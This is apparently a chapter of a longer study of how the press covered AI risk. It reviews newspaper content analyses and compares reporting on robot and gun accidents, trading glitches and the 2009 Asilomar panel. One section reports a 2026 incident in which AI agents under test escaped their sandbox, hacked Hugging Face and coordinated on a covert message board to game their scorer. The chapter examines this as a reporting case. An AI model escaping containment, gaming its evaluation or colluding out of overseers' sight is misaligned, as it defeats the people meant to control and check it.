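For each year, Chuan and colleagues report the number of articles on the leading topic and their percentage of that year's sample, and the figure of 67 is calculated from these. In 2014, for example, six business articles made up 60 percent, so the sample contained ten articles from that year. The same calculation gives 4 articles for 2009, 6 each for 2010 and 2011, 9 for 2012, 8 for 2013 and 24 for 2015. The figures for 2016 to 2018 bring the total to exactly 399, so the reconstruction is probably right. Only one coded article in six predates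 2016, and 2018 alone supplied more than twice as many as 2009 to 2015 combined.

They report finding 2,485 articles before sampling, but the figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 is exactly the number from the *Los Angeles Times*, so they may have counted that newspaper twice. The sample was proportional to the totals, so the 67 early articles represent between 370 and 420 articles. That is about one article a week containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" across five large newspapers combined.

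Coverage grew in all the studies, but at different times. In Nguyen and Hekman's sample it nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015. Cools and colleagues found a strong increase from 2013 in articles connected with work, education and the arts, while in Austria the marked growth began in about 2015. The dates probably differ because the studies used different search terms and covered different countries. Fast and Horvitz were also looking for the end of a long decline, which would have come before the boom.

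Some of this agreement comes from counting the same articles more than once. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) criticize the largest studies because *The New York Times* dominates them. It supplied two-thirds of the articles that Chuan and colleagues found and is one of only two newspapers in the Cools study. The criticism applies less to Nguyen and Hekman, who took far more articles from *The Guardian*. Tabloids are almost absent, with only 14 of the 2,211 articles coming from the *New York Post*, so these studies would not have detected it if tabloids wrote about killer robots more than broadsheets did.

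### How favourable the coverage was

The Austrian study is the best independent check on the American result. Brantner and Saurwein searched for German-language articles on robots, algorithms and automation as well as AI. Coders judged about 44 percent of them positive or fairly positive and about 17 percent negative or fairly negative, with most of the rest neutral. The ratio of positive to negative articles, about 2.6 to 1, is within the range that Fast and Horvitz found.

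Articles about robots, more than half of the sample, were the most favourable, while articles about algorithms were almost exactly balanced between praise and criticism. Brantner and Saurwein attribute the harsher treatment of algorithms to recent arguments about bias and secrecy, so this finding may not apply to the 1990s.

Chuan and colleagues found a much narrower gap, with benefits in 211 articles (52.9 percent) and risks in 190 (47.6 percent). The gap may be even narrower, because their breakdown of the same articles into those with only risks, only benefits, both or neither adds up to 195 with benefits and 188 with risks.

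However, they measured something different. An article can mention a risk in one sentence and still be enthusiastic overall. Five-sixths of their sample also comes from 2016 or later, and they coded most of the few articles from before 2015 as positive or mixed in overall tone.

Cools and colleagues conclude that coverage was more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and more utopian afterwards, whereas Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout. One possible reason is that Cools and colleagues also searched for "automation", which would bring in articles about factories and lost jobs. They also class articles about the technology's shortcomings as dystopian, and there were probably many of those during the AI winter. But they give no yearly counts of their frames, so readers can't tell how large the early dystopian majority was. Fast and Horvitz plotted every year, and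 their result is the safer one to rely on for *The New York Times*.

Robotic surgery was already in use, and most American newspaper articles about it between 2010 and 2015 were biased against it, according to a study by Ficko, Koo and Hyams that Brantner and Saurwein cite. Brantner and Saurwein also cite Garvey and Maskal, who tested the complaint that the news media are biased against AI and found an overall positive tone in American news. Ryazanov and colleagues object that Garvey and Maskal relied on software whose scoring is hard to inspect. This limits how much the Garvey and Maskal result adds, although the result agrees with what human readers found.

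### Which risks appeared, and in how much detail

The most common risk in both the five American newspapers and the Austrian sample was that the technology would not work properly. In Austria, it appeared in 35 percent of the articles that mentioned any risk. Such "shortcomings" are a broad category, and articles about machines without common sense would be only one kind. Lost jobs came second in both studies. Loss of human autonomy and control appeared in 79 Austrian articles, which is 17 percent of those that mentioned a risk and just under 7 percent of the whole sample.

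Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Articles were most specific about misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical shortcomings, and on average described all five in more detail than any benefit. They were vague about threats to human existence, runaway technology and unforeseeable dangers. A typical article on these subjects therefore seems to have told readers that something terrible might happen without explaining how, although Wiener's 1960 explanation would have fitted into a paragraph.

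The sample includes few early articles, so this vagueness may be mainly a feature of the years after 2015. The same is true of the finding that 61 percent of articles were episodic. Articles about threats tended to be thematic instead. Business articles were the most likely to be episodic, probably because many reported one company's new product.

Nguyen and Hekman counted references to biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and false information. They found at least one in more than half of their articles, although the percentage and the number of articles they report don't quite match. Their word list had no entry for loss of control, so the study cannot show whether that fear was growing. Their software placed only 2 articles from 2012 in a group about governing AI, compared with 84 from 2019, so the complaint that lawmakers had fallen behind the technology seems to have been rare in these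 outlets before 2015.

Ouchchy and colleagues report that the tone of articles about ethics shifted slightly from enthusiastic to critical between 2014 and 2015. The shift fits the rest of the evidence, but they found very few articles from those years, and by 2016 the two tones were closer to equally common again.

### Why "mostly optimistic" and "increasingly worried" are both true

One of the two findings compares favourable articles with unfavourable ones, and the other tracks a single concern over time. These invented figures for one newspaper are consistent with both.

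| Invented figures | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 100 | 400 |
| Optimistic | 50 | 200 |
| Pessimistic | 20 | 80 |
| Mention loss of control | 2 | 24 |

Optimistic articles outnumber pessimistic ones by two and a half to one in both years. The share of AI articles that mention loss of control triples, from 2 percent to 6 percent, and because the newspaper publishes four times as many AI articles, the number that mention it rises twelvefold. A regular reader could reasonably feel that the newspaper had become obsessed with loss of control, even though 94 percent of its AI articles in the later year never mention it.

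An article can also be in both groups, because Fast and Horvitz recorded a concern if a single paragraph expressed it but averaged all the relevant paragraphs to get the tone. A cheerful feature about household robots that included one paragraph on a professor's worry about losing control of them would count as optimistic and as a mention of loss of control.

The reasons for pessimism also changed. In 1988 a pessimistic article was likely to say that the machines could not do what their makers had promised, while by 2015 it might say that they would soon be able to do far too much. The later worry depends on a good deal of confidence in the technology. Because the optimism scale covered technical progress as well as effects on society, an article about a rapid advance could score high for optimism while giving readers a reason to worry. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article in which computer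 scientists were both impressed and alarmed by the same advances.

Neither result can show whether the press was too frightened or too complacent, because that depends on how dangerous the machines were, which a count of articles does not measure.

### Who was quoted, and who was held responsible

People from business were the most common sources. Chuan and colleagues found them in 64.7 percent of articles, compared with 29.1 percent for scientists and 23.6 percent for experts outside science. Scientists appeared relatively more often between 2009 and 2012, but the study has only 25 articles from those four years.

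Companies may be why the coverage was favourable, since a firm with a product to sell has every reason to stress its benefits. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. But a reporter writing about a promising new product has to contact the company anyway, so the choice of subject could explain both the source and the tone. According to Brantner and Saurwein, Allen and Castro found a similar pattern in American coverage of technology in general from 1986 to 2013, with civil society groups and government more likely than industry to raise problems.

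Few experts appeared in print. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study by Brennen and others of thirty years of American and British news, in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the attention given to such experts. Women made up 6 percent of the sample. With so few experts in the news, coverage could shift noticeably if two or three well-known people changed their minds.

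Brantner and Saurwein also recorded who blamed whom. They looked for statements that held someone responsible for a problem or called on someone to solve it, and found them in 13.7 percent of the Austrian articles. Of the articles that mentioned a risk, 68 percent held nobody responsible. In each year from 2016, at least 19 percent of all articles contained a statement of either kind, so the proportion before 2016 must have been below the overall 13.7 percent.

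Where the articles did name someone, they named industry in 45 percent of cases and politicians in 23 percent. Business people made about a third of these statements, and more than two-thirds of their statements were about business. Politicians made only 5 percent of the statements.

The figures matter for the arguments about commercial pressure and deployment speed, because making either one means assigning fault. In Austria before 2016, most articles about a risk seem to have described how a machine might fail or take jobs without addressing whether anyone should have prevented it. Whether American articles did the same is unknown, since none of the American studies coded responsibility in this way.

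### Whether the pattern lasted

Favourable coverage continued for several years after 2015, and worry kept growing. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles discussing ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018, and the share discussing politics or policy rose from 22 percent in 2016 to 37 percent in 2018. Nguyen and Hekman also found that coverage became more critical over time.

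The most careful later evidence on tone comes from *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, June 2025). Eleven coders read articles published in the two years before November 2022 in quality and tabloid newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The most common frame was progress, at 35.5 percent, and most uses of it were favourable, typically presenting AI as a help with everyday problems. Ethics was the least common of the predefined frames. Apart from journalists, business people were still the most frequent speakers, with scientists close behind.

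Zai and colleagues also ran software on the articles and got a more negative result. Human coders found mainly favourable positions in the frames about progress and the economy, while the software classified them as mainly unfavourable. The researchers think the software missed the context, as it might by scoring the word "cancer" as negative in an article about a cure. Nguyen and Hekman also used software to measure tone, and scored *The New York Times* slightly negative between 2010 and 2021. Fast and Horvitz found the newspaper's coverage optimistic, but part of the difference may come from the method rather than the journalism.

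OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, just after the last of those articles was published. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months on either side of the launch, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and sentences about AI became more likely to involve danger. They did not count optimistic and pessimistic articles, so their study doesn't show whether most articles were still favourable after the launch.

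*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of three newspapers, one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian, between June 2020 and September 2023. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or with the effects of climate change. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that the coverage often treated AI as unavoidable but its consequences as uncertain. A scale from pessimism to optimism would not clearly capture either attitude, and nobody seems to have counted how often newspapers took the same view before 2016.

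## How accidents involving machines were reported

After an accident, a court or board of inquiry often establishes what happened. Its findings can show whether press reports were accurate, which a count of articles cannot. This section compares seven cases. Six date from 1979 to 2015: three deaths in factories, one gun that fired on its own side, and two failures of automated trading. The seventh is a computer break-in by AI agents in 2026. All seven became famous, so they may not be typical.

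### Three deaths in factories

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a robot fetched parts from storage racks. On 25 January 1979 the robot was running slowly and, according to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, Williams reportedly climbed into the rack to get the parts himself. The robot's arm hit him in the head and killed him instantly. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, claiming the one-ton machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* records that the jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million. The museum headed its account "Robot Kills Auto Worker", although the jury had held the manufacturer responsible.

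Kenji Urada, aged 37, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. A blog post titled *Homicidial robot* (2020) reproduces, without attribution, a newspaper report apparently from that December. The report began, "An industrial robot has killed a worker who was trying to repair it". In the next paragraph, the local Labour Standards Bureau said that Urada had entered a prohibited area around the robot, whose arm then pinned him against a machine that cuts gears.

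The opening sentence therefore attributed Urada's death to the robot, while the bureau attributed it to Urada himself. Neither explained why the robot could still move with a repairman beside it, which a safety engineer would probably ask first. Other workers killed by robots in Japan in those years had also come within reach of a working machine. One had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and another had restarted a robot before he was completely out of its way.

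The Volkswagen death, at the end of June 2015, produced many more headlines. A 22-year-old contractor was helping to install a robot at the company's plant in Baunatal, Germany, when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. The headline of Time's *Robot Kills Man at Volkswagen Plant* (2015) was typical, and *Volkswagen* (2015), from the German public broadcaster DW, used "Robot kills worker installing it". But both outlets also reported that the company suspected human error. So did the Associated Press, in a story that Fox Business published as *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*. In its first sentence a robot "has killed a contractor", and in its fourth the company's spokesman, Heiko Hillwig, says the robot was probably not at fault.

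The *Financial Times* gave two details that might have calmed some readers. The man was reportedly inside the safety cage that normally keeps people away from such a robot, and the robot was not one of the new lightweight models that work beside people without a cage. These details come from two articles that quoted the newspaper and are now in the AI Incident Database, an archive of press reports on failures of automated systems.

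"Human error" is a weak explanation, however. The factory's owner offered it within days of the death, and Hillwig did not say whose error he meant. It could have been made by the victim, a colleague or whoever planned the installation. *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, by safety researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, was more careful and called it unclear whether an engineering or human error had caused the death. German prosecutors were considering whether to bring charges and, if so, against whom.

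### How a headline assigns blame

The headline "Robot kills worker" presents the death as something the robot did. "Worker dies in robot cell" would describe the same event without attributing the death to anyone or anything. Because it mentions the place (a cell is the fenced area in which a robot works), a reader is more likely to wonder how the worker came to be there and why the machine was running.

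Headlines about a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant differed in how they described the robot's role. Gawker's *Worker Crushed to Death by Robot in Volkswagen Plant* mentioned the man first but still identified the robot as what crushed him. In *Man dies in robot accident at Volkswagen. Who is responsible?* (2015), Cosmos did not specify what killed him and asked directly who was responsible, which suited a case that prosecutors had not yet decided.

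Officials described accidents differently. In July 1984 a hydraulic robot in Michigan pinned a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience, and he died. Federal safety researchers described the case in NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, subtitled "Die Cast Operator Pinned by Robot", and it also appeared as CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*. The second title is very cautious and leaves out how the robot was involved. Both reports explain, as a headline hardly could, that the robot trapped him against a steel safety pole meant to restrict the movement of its arm.

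The headline "Robot kills worker" can suggest that the machine had a motive. This must be largely because readers know the word "robot" from films in which robots do have motives. "Lightning kills golfer" has the same grammar, but nobody concludes that the lightning had a motive, and "Conveyor kills worker" would probably not alarm anyone about conveyors.

Wording that names no agent is also biased. "Worker dies in robot cell" can lead readers to think the worker should have stayed out, and it draws attention away from an employer who saved money on safety guards as much as "Robot kills worker" does. After the verdict in the Williams case, an editor could have written "Robot maker must pay $10 million over death", which is nearly as short and mentions the company.

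### The gun at Lohatla

The clearest case of a later inquiry contradicting early coverage comes from South Africa. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during a live-fire exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "rogue gun" that swung through a full circle and sprayed hundreds of shells. It reported that an officer tried to shut the gun down but failed "because the computer gremlin had taken over". It also quoted an army spokesman who assumed that the problem was mechanical.

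Three days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave Parliament a different account, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just cleared a stoppage when the gun swung to the left and fired a short burst along the line of neighbouring guns. He said all eight guns were in manual mode, meaning their crews had aimed them and clamped the barrels in place. If he was right, no computer was aiming the gun. Lekota asked the media not to speculate about the cause.

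His appeal had little effect on websites abroad. Two days later Gizmodo, a technology site, ran the headline "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9" and wrote of the "crazed robot's handlers". The Register asked in the subheading of *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) whether a software glitch was to blame. Democracy Now! published *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) a week after the minister's statement.

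Some writers objected. Lemonodor's *A Taste Of The Future* (2007), a blog post, compared Gizmodo's story with the minister's figures to show how badly they matched. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's, who called it a tragic accident but said "it is not a robot gone out of control". MountainRunner's *Automation not a factor in ‘Robotic rampage’?* (2007) observed that the mere presence of automation can change the debate over an incident.

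Lekota announced the board of inquiry's findings in January 2008. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a part connecting the gun's hand-operated controls to the gearbox that turns it had broken. Pins had sheared on ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008) added in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police had ruled out both a software fault and human negligence.

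The accounts never agreed even on how much the gun had fired.

| Account | Shells fired | Movement | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues, 13 October 2007 | Hundreds | Full circle | A jam, exploding rounds and a "computer gremlin" |
| Lekota in Parliament, 16 October 2007 | 15 to 20 in an eighth of a second | To the left | Still under investigation |
| Gizmodo, 18 October 2007 | Hundreds | Back and forth | A software bug |
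| Engelbrecht, 25 January 2008 | Eight in two seconds | 90 degrees to the left | Mechanical failure |

The minister's figure can't be right if the first report gave the correct rate of fire. At 550 shells a minute, a barrel fires about nine a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take roughly two seconds. Firing them in an eighth of a second would require a rate of more than 7,000 a minute. The official account was therefore not reliable in every detail, although the newspapers were wrong about the robot.

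There are also reasons to be cautious about the board's conclusions. The public learned of them from a briefing by the minister whose department owned the guns, and in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* an opposition party was still demanding the report itself under a later minister. Richard Young, the head of a defence company that had worked on air defence artillery upgrades, rejected the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a permitted arc, were apparently missing. In October he had told ITWeb, the South African technology site Engelbrecht wrote for, that such programmes were often rushed because they were funded year by year, and that he would not be surprised if major shortcuts had been taken in testing the upgrades.

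Calling the gun "berserk" drew readers' attention away from two accounts of human fault. Lekota said a manufacturer had kept quiet about an earlier failure, and Young said the army had left out a standard safety device.

### Trading programs

Automated trading is a useful comparison because a trading program, unlike a robot, has no body that could be described as going berserk. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The press soon called it the "flash crash". One early explanation was that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million", a mistake known as a "fat finger" error.

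The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, gave another explanation that September. A large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.

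The selling program worked as its user had instructed, but the instruction was a bad one for the conditions. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the market and contributing to the crash. Over five years, blame had moved from a typing error that never happened to the algorithm and the people who used it, and then to Sarao.

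On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million". The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept generating orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for its inadequate safeguards.

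The factory headline, "Robot kills worker", makes the machine the culprit. The word "glitch" in the *Times* headline leaves hardly any culprit, and the firm appears as the victim even though its staff missed the warnings. Readers of either headline would learn nothing about the people who could have prevented the accident.

A likely reason for the difference is that the factory robots and the gun had bodies, and anyone can picture a robot arm or a gun barrel moving by itself. But these machines also killed people, whereas the programs lost money, and calling a death a glitch would seem callous, so the two explanations can't be separated using these cases. The South African coverage does suggest that having a body contributes something, because journalists who suspected faulty software still wrote about a crazed robot.

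### Whether a factory death says anything about larger dangers

In 2015 Seth Baum and Trevor White argued in the *Guardian* article "When robots kill" that the story of one factory death can usefully draw attention to larger dangers. The argument has some merit, because a danger that lies decades ahead gives reporters no events to cover, and people who would never read an essay on machine intelligence will read about a death at Volkswagen. A journalist reporting such a death can also ask what will happen when machines choose more of their own actions.

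An ordinary industrial accident reveals very little about intelligent machines. The typical factory robot makes no judgements about people, and a power press would do comparable harm to anyone who put an arm in it. The lessons concern fences, switches and training. Such accidents are also fairly common, so it would be odd to treat each one as a warning about superintelligence. Guinness World Records gives 77 robot-related accidents for Britain in 2005, or about one every five days.

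The objection is decisive if the death is meant as evidence. But Baum and White's point is about attention, so the harm that attention can do also matters, and later descriptions of the South African gun accident at Lohatla give some idea of it. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wanted people to discuss failures of military robots "before speculation, incomplete information, and hype fill the gap". In the same passage, they cited Lohatla as the malfunction of "a semi-autonomous robotic cannon", eleven months after the board had announced a mechanical failure.

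The story of the gun was still in use in 2025, when Oyewole, Isike and colleagues opened *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* with it. They wrote that the incident "was believed to be a software error", mentioned mechanical failure as another possibility, and added that it showed a danger of automated weapons "regardless of the cause". But the cause matters a great deal, because a broken linkage can swing a gun that has no computer. An army that took the wrong lesson might inspect its software while leaving sheared pins in ten of its guns.

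The question of responsibility also applies to more capable machines. Williams's family knew whom to sue, but prosecutors in Baunatal had to consider a contractor's team, a factory owner and a robot. The choice would be harder still if the robot had done something its designers could not have predicted. A reporter could use the Volkswagen death to raise that problem, as the headline in Cosmos did, without pretending that the robot was intelligent.

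### "Rogue" agents in 2026

In July 2026 the press covered an incident in which the machines really did choose their own actions. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, when the agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Headlines immediately used the word "rogue", as in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox* attributed the word to OpenAI, but the company statements it quoted were drier, such as "an unprecedented cyber incident". It also reported that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' safety filters for the test.

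In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* provided a check on the wording of early press accounts. It was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, about 1,200 agents that should not have been in contact had shared a covert message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some had received impossible tasks. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described a theft of test solutions. But the investigators found that the attack was part of the agents' research into how to trick the system that scored them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

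The agents were therefore "rogue" in the sense that they acted without permission, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they had dropped the task and turned on their makers. They were mostly trying to score well by means that nobody had approved, which is closer to Wiener's game-playing machine than to a rebellion. However, some agents urged others to sacrifice their own goals for the "collective", which fits that comparison less well.

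The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack. The investigators also relied heavily on one of the models involved, and were not confident they would have caught it lying.

These agents had no bodies and killed nobody, but headlines about them used the word "rogue", while headlines about Knight Capital had used "glitch". A machine that appears to be pursuing a goal seems to attract words like "rogue" even when it has no physical form to picture.

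## How experts' warnings became headlines

The researchers and public figures who warned about AI between 2009 and 2015 left letters, reports and recorded remarks that anyone can compare with what newspapers printed. No court or board of inquiry can check the warnings themselves, because they are about machines that don't exist yet.

### The Asilomar meeting of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel to discuss where the field might lead in the long term. AAAI lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Several members presented highlights at a scientific conference in Pasadena on 15 July, according to the programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later *The New York Times*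 published Markoff's (2009) account, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, on its front page. Fast and Horvitz later noted that the newspaper's coverage of AI began to rise after this story.

The headline suggested that scientists feared machines cleverer than people, but none of the examples in Markoff's first paragraph could outsmart anyone. They were a robot that could recharge itself, computer viruses "that no one can stop", and Predator drones, which people still controlled remotely. The second paragraph describes researchers as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. A photograph of the robot had the caption "Servant now, master later?"

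The body of the *New York Times* story is calmer than its headline. In the fifth paragraph the researchers agree that "we are a long way from Hal", the computer that takes over a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the sixth they "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences", a possibility very close to the worry in the headline. Much of the rest concerns crime, jobs and personal data. Horvitz also compares some technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

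In August, the panel's chairs gave their own account in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One group of panelists suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and the panel generally supported work on verifying how complex systems would behave.

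Markoff published before the report came out, so it is fairer to compare his story with another journalist's. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009) covered the same panel for *New Scientist* two days after Markoff's story and drew on the Pasadena briefing.

| Subject | Markoff, 25 July | Campbell, 27 July | Horvitz and Selman, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway superintelligence | "Generally discounted", in the sixth paragraph | Possible in theory; most members sceptical for the foreseeable future | Overall scepticism |
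| Date of human-level AI | A long way from Hal | Estimates from 20 to 1,000 years | No estimate |
| Criminal use | The researchers' particular focus | Most researchers think they could write a virus that impersonates its victim | No known cases; vigilance advised |
| Weapons | Robots that kill autonomously are here or will be soon | Not mentioned | Targeting is a decision that systems might one day make or advise on |
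| Limits on research | The researchers are debating them | Not mentioned | None proposed |

Campbell also began with a frightening image, "an invasion led by artificially intelligent machines", but corrected it clearly enough that it need not mislead readers. Campbell stated the scepticism plainly, quoted a panelist, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University: "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries", and ended by telling readers that the internet is not about to become self-aware.

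The interim report is also a selective standard for judging the press coverage. Campbell reported that the panelists unanimously thought human-level AI possible in principle, and that some thought it might be only 20 years away. Horvitz and Selman left out both points, so their readers would have come away calmer than the panel's range of estimates justified. The loss of control angle in Markoff's article was already in AAAI's description of the study, which promised a response to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". Markoff quoted almost exactly those words. The description also mentioned films about machines that escape control. Some of the drama in the coverage came from the official text, as it had with the Army's "mathematical robot" in 1946.

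Some researchers thought the panel was too reassuring. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) objected to the planned outreach and argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He expected such machines to serve people, "but not necessarily all humans", and worried about unemployment, surveillance and robot armies working for dictators. He wanted a public debate based neither on film plots nor on assurances that people were in control.

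### Why the panel chose Asilomar

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. They had halted certain experiments beforehand, and the meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. Markoff wrote that the AI group "purposefully evoked" that meeting by choosing the same place. A reader could easily infer that AI researchers now thought their own work dangerous enough to need a halt.

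Horvitz and Selman said they had chosen the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They acknowledged that its symbolism was also a reason, and that the chairs had talked of producing a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975. But they insisted that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers sometimes found disappointingly slow.

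Both accounts describe the echo as deliberate, and Campbell also wrote that the panel had drawn inspiration from 1975. The accounts differ on how much the echo meant. Horvitz and Selman may have written their passage in response to the coverage, since they published it only weeks later, but they don't mention the *Times*. Markoff misdated the meeting to Wednesday 25 February. According to AAAI, it took place on the weekend of 21 and 22 February.

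### How the story changed in retelling

Other publications mostly repeated the opening of Markoff's story. One digest of the *New York Times* article kept only the sentence about researchers being impressed and alarmed. Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried* reprinted the text in India, including the sceptical passage, under a headline that presented robots as the danger. A week after the original, Voice of San Diego (2009) described an intelligence explosion as machines reproducing themselves "like in James Cameron's Terminator movies", films that Markoff had not mentioned.

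Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* asked whether readers should be "quaking in our boots" over dangerous AI anytime soon and answered that a growing number of scientists thought so. Markoff had not reported that. Gizmodo also presented Paul Berg's Nobel Prize as a result of the 1975 meeting, whereas Markoff had mentioned only that Berg organised the meeting and received the prize. But it also quoted an investor, Chris Dixon, who said the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress, not worried about too much". Dixon's remark is closer to the interim report than Gizmodo's headline is.

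Some readers weren't frightened. In a MetaFilter discussion of the article, *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009), one commenter mocked the horror of "a car that drives without a driver" and objected that nearly every virus had a known remedy. The commenters enjoyed arguing about technology online, so their views don't show how a typical *Times* subscriber reacted.

### Cambridge's "Terminator centre"

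In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn attracted far more film comparisons when they proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to study technologies that might wipe out humanity. The university listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI in its announcement.

Price said that gorillas were dying out "not because humans are actively hostile towards them" but because people control the environment in ways that harm them, and that people might one day be in the gorillas' position. He did not predict a war with robots. The Associated Press story, by Hui (2012), *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, kept the idea of harm without hostility, quoting Price on "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". It also mentioned HAL.

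Other outlets again portrayed the machines as hostile. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* announced a centre for "Terminator studies", although further down it quoted Price's fear of machines that are "simply indifferent to us". Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) credited the *Daily Mail* and repeated the phrase for readers in India. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) was about robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". Satherley's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (2012) recounted the film's plot before mentioning Cambridge.

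Small changes of wording did as much damage as the pictures. Price had told the Associated Press that, because nobody knew how serious the risks were, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". In a BBC story that a blog copied under the headline *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012), the scientists call it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of "a potential robot uprising". Price had used the word "dangerous", but his remark, as Hui reported it for the Associated Press, didn't mention an uprising.

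Price had also recalled Tallinn saying that "in his pessimistic moments" he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, collected headlines about the centre, one of which turned this remark into "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". The headline writer left out Tallinn's name and the qualifier about his pessimistic moments, changed an AI accident to robots, and applied his feeling about his own risk to every reader.

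The university contributed to the press's focus on AI. Its press office began the announcement with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an ultra-intelligent machine, mentioned that Good advised the director of *2001*, and gave most of the space to AI and only a few words to the other dangers. Journalists followed that emphasis when they made AI the story, and they added the robot army.

### Famous names

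Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk did the most to bring warnings about AI to a wide public in 2014. Hawking and three co-authors argued, in an article quoted in University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They imagined AI outsmarting financial markets and developing weapons that people could not understand. The article said that people would hardly answer a message from aliens due to arrive in a few decades by promising to leave the lights on, yet humanity was treating AI in roughly that way.

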